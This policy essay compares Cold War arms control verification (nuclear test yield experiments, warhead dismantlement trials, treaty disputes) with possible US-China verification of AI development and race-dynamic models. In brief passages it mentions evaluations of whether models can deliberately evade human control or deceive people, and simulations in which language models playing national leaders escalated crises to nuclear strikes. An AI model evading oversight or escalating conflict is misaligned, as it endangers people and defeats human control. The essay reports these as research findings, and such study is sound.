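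The Reagan administration wanted an on-site method called CORRTEX instead. Technicians drill a hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and they calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The administration said the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The physicist Lamb noted that it was more intrusive than seismic methods because foreigners had to work beside the weapon. The distance between the bomb and the cable also had to be measured carefully, because near 150 kilotons an error of one metre changed the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

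In Geneva in 1987, specialists from the US and Soviet weapons laboratories helped the diplomats find a solution, which was to test the methods on real explosions. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, part of an archive on cooperation between the laboratories, describes the plan for each country to set off one nuclear device at its own test site while teams from both countries measured the yield there. The foreign ministers signed the agreement on 30 May 1988. The Nevada explosion followed on 17 August and the one in Kazakhstan in September. A local resident reportedly asked whether this was war when a large US Air Force transport landed near the Soviet site.

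The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations measured 140 kilotons. American officials had dismissed this kind of measurement as unreliable. The two results don't show which method was better. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX was at most 16 per cent too high, well within its stated error. Earlier that year, a study for Congress had concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic stations.

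The Senate Intelligence Committee recorded that the two presidents signed new verification rules on 1 June 1990. Ratification followed on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with making this possible. The rules provided for both methods on tests planned above 50 kilotons, so neither side had to concede the argument over which method to use.

The visits also began a long relationship between the laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory considers it fortunate that its staff already knew leading Soviet nuclear scientists when the Soviet Union collapsed. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the personal contact mattered more than the measuring techniques. Participants naturally remember such an event warmly, but their goodwill did not bind their governments, neither of which officially marked the thirtieth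 anniversary.

Van der Vink and Paine thought the experiment addressed the wrong problem. CORRTEX needs a hole drilled beside an announced explosion, so it cannot find secret tests under a complete ban. They argued that the real obstacle to such a ban was that successive US administrations wanted to keep testing. Paine was not a neutral observer, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group with its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan. But their best evidence comes from a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban, and who wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw the method's limits as a virtue because time spent on it held off demands for a ban. Governments could use joint AI research in the same way, to appear to be acting while development continued.

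Scientists also do not have to wait for their governments. In May 1986, two years before the official experiment, the environmental group agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three of its stations around the Soviet test site.

### Taking apart a mock bomb

Inspectors who check that a warhead has been dismantled get closer to its secrets than those who measure an explosion. Britain and Norway began working on this problem in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire them, so the British could not simply show the Norwegians a warhead.

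In June 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed an inspection in Norway with their roles reversed. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed country that had promised to dismantle a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The bomb was a mock-up containing radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The inspectors tracked it with seals and checked the cobalt with a jointly built information barrier, a sealed detector that shows only a pass or a fail. Tracking could show that the object at the end was the same one they had seen at the start, but not that a real country would have handed over a real weapon.

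A second exercise took place in Britain in 2010, and the United States and Sweden later joined the work. Britain, Norway, the United States and Sweden are friendly countries with no reason to cheat each other, so the work tested the equipment and the rules for protecting secrets more than it tested inspection between states that distrust each other. The first exercise used cobalt in place of plutonium, and AI rivals could use a similar substitute. They could practise inspecting a data centre while it trains a model that is already public, so that a mistake would reveal much less.

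### What the AI safety institutes tested

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release in December 2024. The American institute found that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model.

An international network of institutes began work in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first trial on Meta's Llama 3.1, testing its general knowledge, answers in several languages and tendency to make things up. They used testing software from Britain and Singapore, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In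 Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* In 2025 the network tested two models' safeguards in ten languages and found that they were somewhat weaker outside English, and that people still had to check the AI models that graded the answers. A third exercise that year covered AI agents, including leaks of private information, fraud and cybersecurity.

The institutes cared more about getting the same score from the same test than about the scores themselves. This is difficult because small changes in wording or settings can alter a model's answers. Nuclear scientists had a similar difficulty. For a US test of 62 kilotons, estimates from CORRTEX data averaged 110 kilotons when analysts used 4.5 milliseconds of the recording, and 60 when they used a narrower stretch. Rivals will argue about such choices after a test unless they agree on them first.

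China took part in none of these exercises, although Mandarin was one of the ten languages. Chinese institutions have formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called its emergence a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. Much like Britain and Norway's work on warheads, the network's exercises have improved procedures among friends but provide little evidence of whether rivals would accept them.

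Commercial rivals have gone a little further. Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's public models in August 2025. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that the two companies came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models in 2026, but did not. An arrangement between Washington and Beijing will not be easy if one between two American companies can fall through.

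### What rivals can share

Sharing safety research is risky when the same knowledge makes a model more capable. Bucknall and colleagues checked four areas of research for four dangers: that joint work advances AI everywhere, helps the rival more, exposes secrets, or gives the rival a chance to do harm. The risks below are the main ones they discuss.

| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
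| Verification | Confirming how much compute a training run used | A rival plants a hidden flaw in the shared tool or learns about the other side's hardware |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standard to suit their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A rival uses it to build stronger models or tampers with it |
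| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The test reveals secrets or ways to draw out dangerous abilities |

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" judges verification and protocols easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations. Verification usually confirms something the owner already knows, such as the size of a training run, so it need not teach either side how to build a better model. To guard against flaws planted in the verification tools, the paper suggests developing them in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Evaluations are harder to share because a good tester tries to get the most out of a model, and the methods for doing so can also help developers. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" made models markedly better at many tasks. A precise test for a dangerous ability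 also gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure their progress.

The ranking covers only risk, because Bucknall and colleagues did not try to compare the benefits. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) regards exchanging testing methods as one of the most valuable things the two countries could do. He means tests of whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control, which are among the most sensitive evaluations. He would have the countries share whatever adds much more safety than capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can yet measure safety or capability that precisely, so officials would have to judge case by case. Where details are too risky to share, he would have the two sides discuss their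 general approach to testing.

Sheehan thinks that experts who talk at length can tell whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, though he does not expect the talks to show whether China is telling the truth. He considers serious thought about a danger useful evidence of what the other side may do. That is plausible, but the Soviet Union understood biological weapons very well while secretly making them.

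Some Chinese experts have made similar proposals. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for rigorous tests of whether models can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people, and for repeatable tests by third parties. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists joint or parallel scenario exercises among Chinese proposals. Cybersecurity is another candidate for joint tests. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok's (2026) coverage of the September talks, experts named it as a weakness both countries share.

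American and Chinese scientists are used to working together. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count in which China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and kept that place. However, most American safety papers have no foreign authors, and writing a paper together is much easier than letting the other side's equipment into a data centre.

### An experiment like that of 1988

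The paper by Shih and colleagues, itself joint work, discusses how the United States and China could develop verification methods that both trust. It recommends doing more research and testing, and involving public authorities and industry, before settling on any arrangement. Both are needed because only companies know how their data centres run and only governments can allow foreign instruments into them.

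A first experiment could follow the pattern of 1988. An American data centre would train a small public model while Chinese engineers estimated the compute from their own power sensors. The Americans would then disclose the true figure, and the two teams would repeat the exercise in China. Testing in both countries matters because different chips need different corrections, as different rocks did in the nuclear tests. If a Chinese chip did half as many operations as an American one for the same electricity, engineers using sensors calibrated only in America would estimate a run of 10²² FLOP at 2 × 10²², and an honest operator would appear to have underreported its compute.

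Export controls could block a joint test. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk in Russia, and the Soviet Union accepted within months. Washington then decided it could not supply the equipment, because it had tightened technology controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. American controls on AI chips could have the same effect unless officials wrote an exception for the test.

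Who should run such tests is disputed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a June 2026 paper by two scientists at an American government laboratory, argues that diplomats cannot run them alone. Missile inspectors measure physical things, and experts on both sides know how to interpret the results. Nobody has a comparable way of showing that a military AI system will not act dangerously. The paper cites simulations in which language models playing national leaders escalated crises, sometimes as far as nuclear strikes. Those models are now well out of date, but there is still no agreed measurement. The paper calls for AI researchers to define what inspectors should look for, and to work with arms control specialists much as Cold War scientists did at the Pugwash conferences.

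The paper also acknowledges an objection to its argument. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors after decades of negotiation, partly because so many companies and governments do the research, and software is probably even harder to inspect. The paper argues that this difficulty makes the danger more urgent, which is true but does not make verification more feasible.

The history of nuclear testing supports involving scientists early but choosing them carefully. Van der Vink and Paine complained that the institutions judging whether a test ban could be verified opposed further limits on testing. Similarly, many of the people best able to design AI verification work for the companies it would restrain. Not all of those companies resist it. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing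 AI development. Even so, the other country's experts should be free to try to break any tools the companies build.

The Group of Scientific Experts took 20 years, which would be far too long for AI, but the science did not cause the delay. By the late 1960s, seismologists could already monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. The 1988 experiment, which needed only two governments, was far quicker. The first explosion came 11 weeks after the ministers signed the agreement, and ratification came about two years after that. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos at the time, recalled in Lab-to-Lab's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* that nobody would have believed the experiment possible a year earlier.

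That speed depended on equipment that already worked, whereas Harack and colleagues expect the equipment for checking data centres to take years. The objection is therefore a good reason not to wait for 50 countries to agree on every procedure, but a weaker argument against a test between two countries. This is especially so for a test of power sensors or network taps, which will stay useful longer than a test written for a particular model. Washington and Beijing could begin by testing those devices while engineers work on the other equipment.

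## How much openness rivals accept and how much checking is enough

Joint tests can show how well a power sensor or a network tap detects cheating, but not whether a government should let its rival install one, or how much doubt the rival should accept if the government refuses. Governments struggled with both questions in missile arms control. With AI, openness could also add to the danger, because a government that knows exactly how close its rival is in AI development may take more risks than one that has to guess.

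### Enough to catch a cheat, too little to help an enemy

Arms control ought to be common. States spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, and two rivals who agree to stop at the same point keep the same balance of power for less money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why they seldom do. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman thought this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side look anywhere it likes. Their own explanation is a trade-off between transparency and security:

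1. A deal can leave both sides better off, because it saves them the cost of arming or fighting.
2. A state that could arm in secret keeps the deal only if the other side is likely enough to catch it. This sets a minimum level of monitoring.
3. Monitoring reveals more than compliance. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.
4. A side that learns too much does better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. The host foresees this, which sets a maximum.
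5. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring satisfies both sides.

The argument depends most on the third step. Without it, the two sides in Coe and Vaynman's model can always find a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, because they can monitor each other as closely as they like. With perfect monitoring, a side that cheated would gain no more than if it had armed without a treaty, because its rival would see the arming at once and respond just as fast. The assumption that the rival could respond just as fast is doubtful for AI, because a country that had kept an agreement for five years might have lost the engineers it needed to catch up.

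Iraq in the 1990s is a clear case of the trade-off. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes, which also protected him personally. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at these sites, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger to the regime, which suggests that their complaints of spying were more than an excuse to hide weapons.

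Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections to hide its weakness. The naval powers limited their battleships in 1922 and 1930 without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the work. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, but Britain's stocks of some war material were dangerously low, and it relied on other countries not knowing. At a Cabinet committee in 1933, one speaker feared that inspection would disclose "the nakedness of the land" to France, which was counting on a British guarantee. An AI company whose latest training run had failed might resist inspectors for the same reason.

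Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology in return, and decided they could not accept their own proposal. In the INF Treaty, the two sides settled for continuous monitoring at one factory each, and only for a limited number of years.

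Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

### Missiles, biotechnology and data centres

Some technologies leave more room for a deal than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 weapon technologies on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises the minimum in Coe and Vaynman's argument. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement, which lowers the maximum.

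| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships: limits that states checked with their own intelligence |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, drones, cyber weapons: almost no limits, and none with effective verification |

When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet missiles and space rockets were hard to tell apart because they used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the two were easier to distinguish, because the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two governments then agreed on limits without inspectors.

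Coe and Vaynman credit this success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets. Their evidence is good, because American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space facilities by 1962. Sharper photographs help little if the two rockets look the same. For AI, this suggests that better sensors may not be enough unless training looks different from other computing.

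Biotechnology is much harder to monitor than missiles. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, gives the example of a fermenter in *Proving the Negative* (2026). It can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building it is in may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to have the same problems, because code hides a system's purpose and both armies and companies will use AI very widely. Daley places the data centres that train frontier models between missiles and biotechnology in difficulty. They are large, use a lot of power and depend on a few suppliers, but the same machines may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

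How much inspectors need to see depends largely on what the agreement limits. To enforce a ban on military AI, they would have to work out what each model was for. A limit on training compute would apply to every large model, so they would only have to recognise training and measure its size. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option between the world wars, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. That ban would have been easier to check but very expensive for the economy. A compute limit is a milder version of that trade-off. It would make data centres more like warships, which were easy to recognise, but the other work inside them would be just as secret.

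A technology can also become harder to control. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell which were military. By the late 1970s satellites and spacecraft had many uses, and the superpowers failed to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. AI training may likewise become harder to monitor if developers learn to spread it across many ordinary data centres.

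Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate how they use such technologies instead of limiting what they possess. A country can see a drone cross its border without knowing anything about the drone's software. But it can respond only after the violation, which is much less tolerable when a frontier model has helped someone make a biological weapon than when a drone has strayed.

### How likely detection has to be

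The minimum level of monitoring depends on what a cheat could win. Let G be the gain from undetected cheating, L the loss from detected cheating and p the probability of detection. On average, cheating brings

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

p > G / (G + L)

If L and G are both 10, the detection probability must exceed 0.5. The threshold rises to 0.75 if G is 30 and to 0.9 if G is 90. In Coe and Vaynman's more detailed model, monitoring must also be closer when a country would gain more from cheating. For example, a country with a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one with a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons add little to an arsenal of 100.

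For AI, the size of G is a matter of opinion. A leader who expects a secret training run to bring a few months' advantage might put it at 10. One who believes the winner of the race will dominate the world for decades would put it far above 90, and might cheat under inspections that would deter almost anyone else.

Harsher penalties can make up for weaker monitoring. With G at 90, raising L from 10 to 90 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. But the threat must be believable, and the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. If G and L are both 10 and a government punishes only half the violations it detects, a cheater would break even on average even if inspectors caught every violation.

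Detection must also come early enough. A state that has finished training a banned model and copied the weights may keep its gain after inspectors discover the violation. If they always discover it too late, cheating brings G − L, which is 80 when G is 90 and L is 10.

The invented figures below add the host's side of the problem. In this example, the agreement is worth 15 to the host, so the host refuses any access that could harm it by more than 15.

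| Monitoring of a data centre | Chance of detecting a banned run in time | Cost to the host if its rival exploits what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chip counts and network taps as well | 0.6 | 8 |
| Resident inspectors as well | 0.8 | 20 |
| Access to code and training data as well | 0.95 | 60 |

With L at 10 and G at 10, chip counts and network taps are enough, and the host can accept them. With G at 30, the agreement needs resident inspectors, whom the host will refuse. Managed access might make them acceptable to the host by limiting what they learn, if it reduced the harm to the host from 20 to below 15 without hiding violations. With G at 90, the inspectors need the code and training data, and the harm would have to fall by more than three-quarters for the host to agree.

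### Three inspections or seven

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, so governments have to judge how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to Daley, Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

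Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements. A calculation shows why seismology alone could not have settled the matter. Suppose ten tremors a year remain unexplained, and inspectors choose at random which to visit and always recognise the site of a nuclear test. The table gives their chance of finding at least one secret test.

| Secret tests among the ten tremors | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
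|---|---|---|
| One | 30 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Three | 71 per cent | 99 per cent |

Three inspections look inadequate to an official who fears a single secret test, but much better to one who thinks a useful weapons programme needs several tests. Seismologists could estimate how many tremors would remain unexplained, but not how much one secret test would matter or how much spying seven inspections would allow.

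Opponents of a test ban could also exploit real technical doubts. A bomb that explodes in a large enough underground cavity shakes the ground less. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents could assume that a cheat would manage this, while supporters could point to the difficulty and to what a cheat would risk if caught. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have similar arguments about what size of undeclared training run inspectors must be able to find, and how quickly, and someone who wants the talks to fail can always describe a run that the inspectors would miss.

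In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader, can also lead rivals to sign agreements. Rivals that had expected each other to cheat may then take a calculated risk on a deal with intensive verification. The Soviet Union seems to fit this pattern, since it accepted foreign inspections within two years of Mikhail Gorbachev taking power.

### Daley's feedback loop

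Daley's main claim is that these problems make one another worse in AI. He considers an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare every training run above a compute threshold and let each other monitor it. Fear of spying leads each government to provide less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

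AI can increase the risk that monitoring exposes secrets, because it is good at drawing conclusions from scraps of information. Regular reports on how many chips a data centre is using might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its equipment is. An analyst who combined these reports with satellite pictures, job advertisements and chip purchases might work out when the next model is due. The monitored side must also expect its rival to store the data and analyse them again with better AI. More powerful monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

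Daley proposes making the evidence of compliance separable from the secrets around it, a property he calls filterability. Sealed auditing computers that report only a pass or a fail are one attempt at this. The host should be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and passed on. Engineers would test how much secret information a rival could learn by asking many questions and combining the answers with other data. Daley also wants a panel that both sides trust to test possible evasions in advance, to make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection whenever a deal is close. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a system would withstand a hostile state, and expects it only to slow the loop.

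The loop is plausible, but Daley does not measure its strength. The INF talks suggest it has a limit, since the United States asked for less access once it considered having to grant the same. American AI companies have many secrets, so Washington might moderate its demands again. The prospect of granting equal access would not restrain opponents who want the talks to fail.

### When knowing a rival's progress is dangerous

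Openness can increase danger even if nobody uses it for spying or attack. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

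The model also includes enmity, e. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it does not mind who wins. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0 | 0 |
| Only its own capability | 33 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42 per cent | 42 per cent |

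Ignorance is safest in both columns, although a real laboratory usually has some idea of its own abilities. When both teams know everything, the danger comes from close races. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster, while a leader that is at least 1 ahead can choose complete safety. When enmity is lower, openness can be safer than private knowledge, as the right-hand column shows, because a weak team that cannot see its rival's ability takes large risks even if the rival is equally weak.

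In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If d is a state's lead after subtracting safety from capability, its probability of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99 per cent if m is 10.

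When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and when luck matters a lot, even close rivals gain little by neglecting safety. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous once m, the measure of decisiveness, exceeded about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.5 wins 95 per cent of the time. Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as researchers become more certain how to reach their goal, as happened during the development of the atomic bomb.

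They also apply the model to the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed the race, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance cannot explain the whole build-up. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 shows that accurate information can also speed up a race. It revealed that the United States was slightly behind in space, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite project that he had let drift.

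Experiments with people are a useful check on such models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants raced in pairs and could move faster by taking unsafe actions. Falling behind made them more likely to do so. This casts some doubt on the idea that a rival will calm down when it learns it is losing. However, an unsafe action raised only the player's own risk of a setback, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides.

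### Conduct and capability

Knowing whether a rival has stopped has a different effect from knowing how strong it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop if the other did, once the danger is high enough. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point. If each finds out only after a very long delay, a firm that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time, and both may race until a disaster occurs.

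Faster detection does not always help, however. If a firm suspects that its rival may never stop, faster detection can tempt it to wait for proof that the rival has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. An AI agreement with moderately good monitoring could therefore leave each government waiting for the other to stop, unless they agreed to stop on the same date.

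Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies firms that can pause and resume development. The longer a firm can hide its internal models, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain mutual restraint. Both papers are about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own AI. If the laboratory publishes proof, others can protect themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often. Rewarding laboratories for reporting increases both the number of warnings and the chance that each warning makes the rival speed up. Over part of the range, doubling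 a laboratory's benefit from reporting doubles both, so the rival speeds up four times as often.

Ding finds that a confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce this reaction. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not offer the same protection, because the rival would receive the message. Warnings can still be worthwhile. A laboratory whose only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would harm everyone will issue a warning only when that benefit outweighs the extra risk from a faster rival.

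Openness is most likely to help when it shows quickly whether a rival is keeping its promises, and when neither side can use what it learns to attack the other. Sharing details of capability is riskier, especially if the rivals are hostile, close in capability, and in a race that a small lead would decide. If one rival is far ahead, or luck matters a lot, the same details may calm them.

For example, Washington could check that China was complying by confirming that its largest training run stayed below an agreed limit. Washington would also learn how close the race was if it saw China's latest scores on a test of cyberattack skills. The two kinds of information overlap, since the size of a training run is a clue to the strength of the model. Daley acknowledges that early warning would mainly help the country that is behind, so a government that expects a lasting advantage from its lead may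 refuse to share either kind.

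## What happens when a party cheats or leaves

A government that detects a violation still has to decide what to do about it. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered four consequences that might deter cheating: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military steps to restore the position it would have held without the agreement, and steps that go further. In practice, the injured government usually first asks questions in private. If the answers do not satisfy it, it may accuse the other party publicly, stop carrying out some of its own obligations and finally withdraw.

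### Commissions without judges

The treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear forces did not set up a court to rule on violations. Each government judged the evidence for itself and raised its concerns in a joint commission, as Podvig and Woolf explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019). The first such commission dates from the 1972 SALT agreements. It met twice a year and generally kept its proceedings secret, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*. Secrecy made it easier for a government to change a practice without appearing to give in.

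In the 2000s one of the later commissions settled a dispute that could have become serious. Russia wanted to put several warheads on the Topol-M, a single-warhead missile. START I banned adding warheads to an existing type, so Russia declared the result a new missile, the RS-24, although the two were essentially identical. This was probably a violation, but both governments wanted to avoid a quarrel, and the United States chose not to object. In 2007 the commission agreed that Russia would attach a red-painted box to the RS-24's container so that inspectors could tell the missiles apart. Podvig and Woolf note that this let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could have.

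### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide missile defences. It also required each side to place any new early-warning radars at the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might guide interceptors. In July 1983 American intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. According to the analyst Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), the Soviet Union had chosen the site largely for convenience, because a legal site near Norilsk had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction.

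Gertz (1985), in *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, used a secret American report to describe the first private exchange. General Richard Ellis asked his Soviet counterpart on the commission, Viktor Starodubov, to halt construction of the radar until they had resolved the dispute. Starodubov called the charge groundless and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis answered that the radar's position and direction meant it could not track the launch or landing of Soviet crewed spacecraft.

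The Reagan administration then publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation. One motive was to answer critics of the missile defence programme Reagan had just announced, which the ABM Treaty did not allow. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 and found that the radar's location broke the treaty, but that the radar would be poor at guiding interceptors. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the US government said that no new treaty on long-range weapons was possible while the radar stood. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", which under international law can entitle the injured party to suspend or end a treaty.

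President Gorbachev agreed in September 1989 to dismantle the radar. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He implied that the armed forces had misled civilian leaders. The Washington Post's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that dismantling had begun in May 1990, nearly seven years after the radar's discovery.

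Diplomacy succeeded partly because both governments were arguing about the same visible building, and Gorbachev wanted the new treaty more than the radar. The United States could also wait without much risk, since the radar never operated and would have added little to Soviet defences. The case is therefore weak evidence that the two governments could have settled a fast and dangerous violation the same way. The ABM Treaty survived the dispute, but the United States left it in 2002 to build missile defences.

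### Twenty years of secret biological work

The Biological Weapons Convention gave its members much weaker means of detecting and responding to cheating. An early British draft included on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed it. According to testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention. Members could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

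In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments had no right to send inspectors to check. In October 1989 a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, gave a much clearer picture of the Soviet biological weapons programme. He had directed one of the four major research institutes in Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian branch, according to CISSM (2019), a University of Maryland research centre. The American and British governments confronted Gorbachev privately, in part to protect other negotiations.

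The Federation of American Scientists records that President Yeltsin told Western leaders about the programme in January 1992 and banned the work by decree. The three governments then agreed on reciprocal visits, but these stopped in the mid-1990s without foreigners having seen Russia's main military laboratories. If other governments never learn what a secret programme achieved, they also cannot be sure that it has ended.

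### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned medium-range missiles launched from the ground but allowed them on ships and aircraft. A state could test a naval missile from a fixed launcher on land, but could not then put the same missile on a truck. American officials concluded that Russia had broken this rule with the 9M729 by testing it over a long distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. Russia said the long-distance test used a different missile. Treaty inspections, which might have helped settle the dispute, had ended in 2001.

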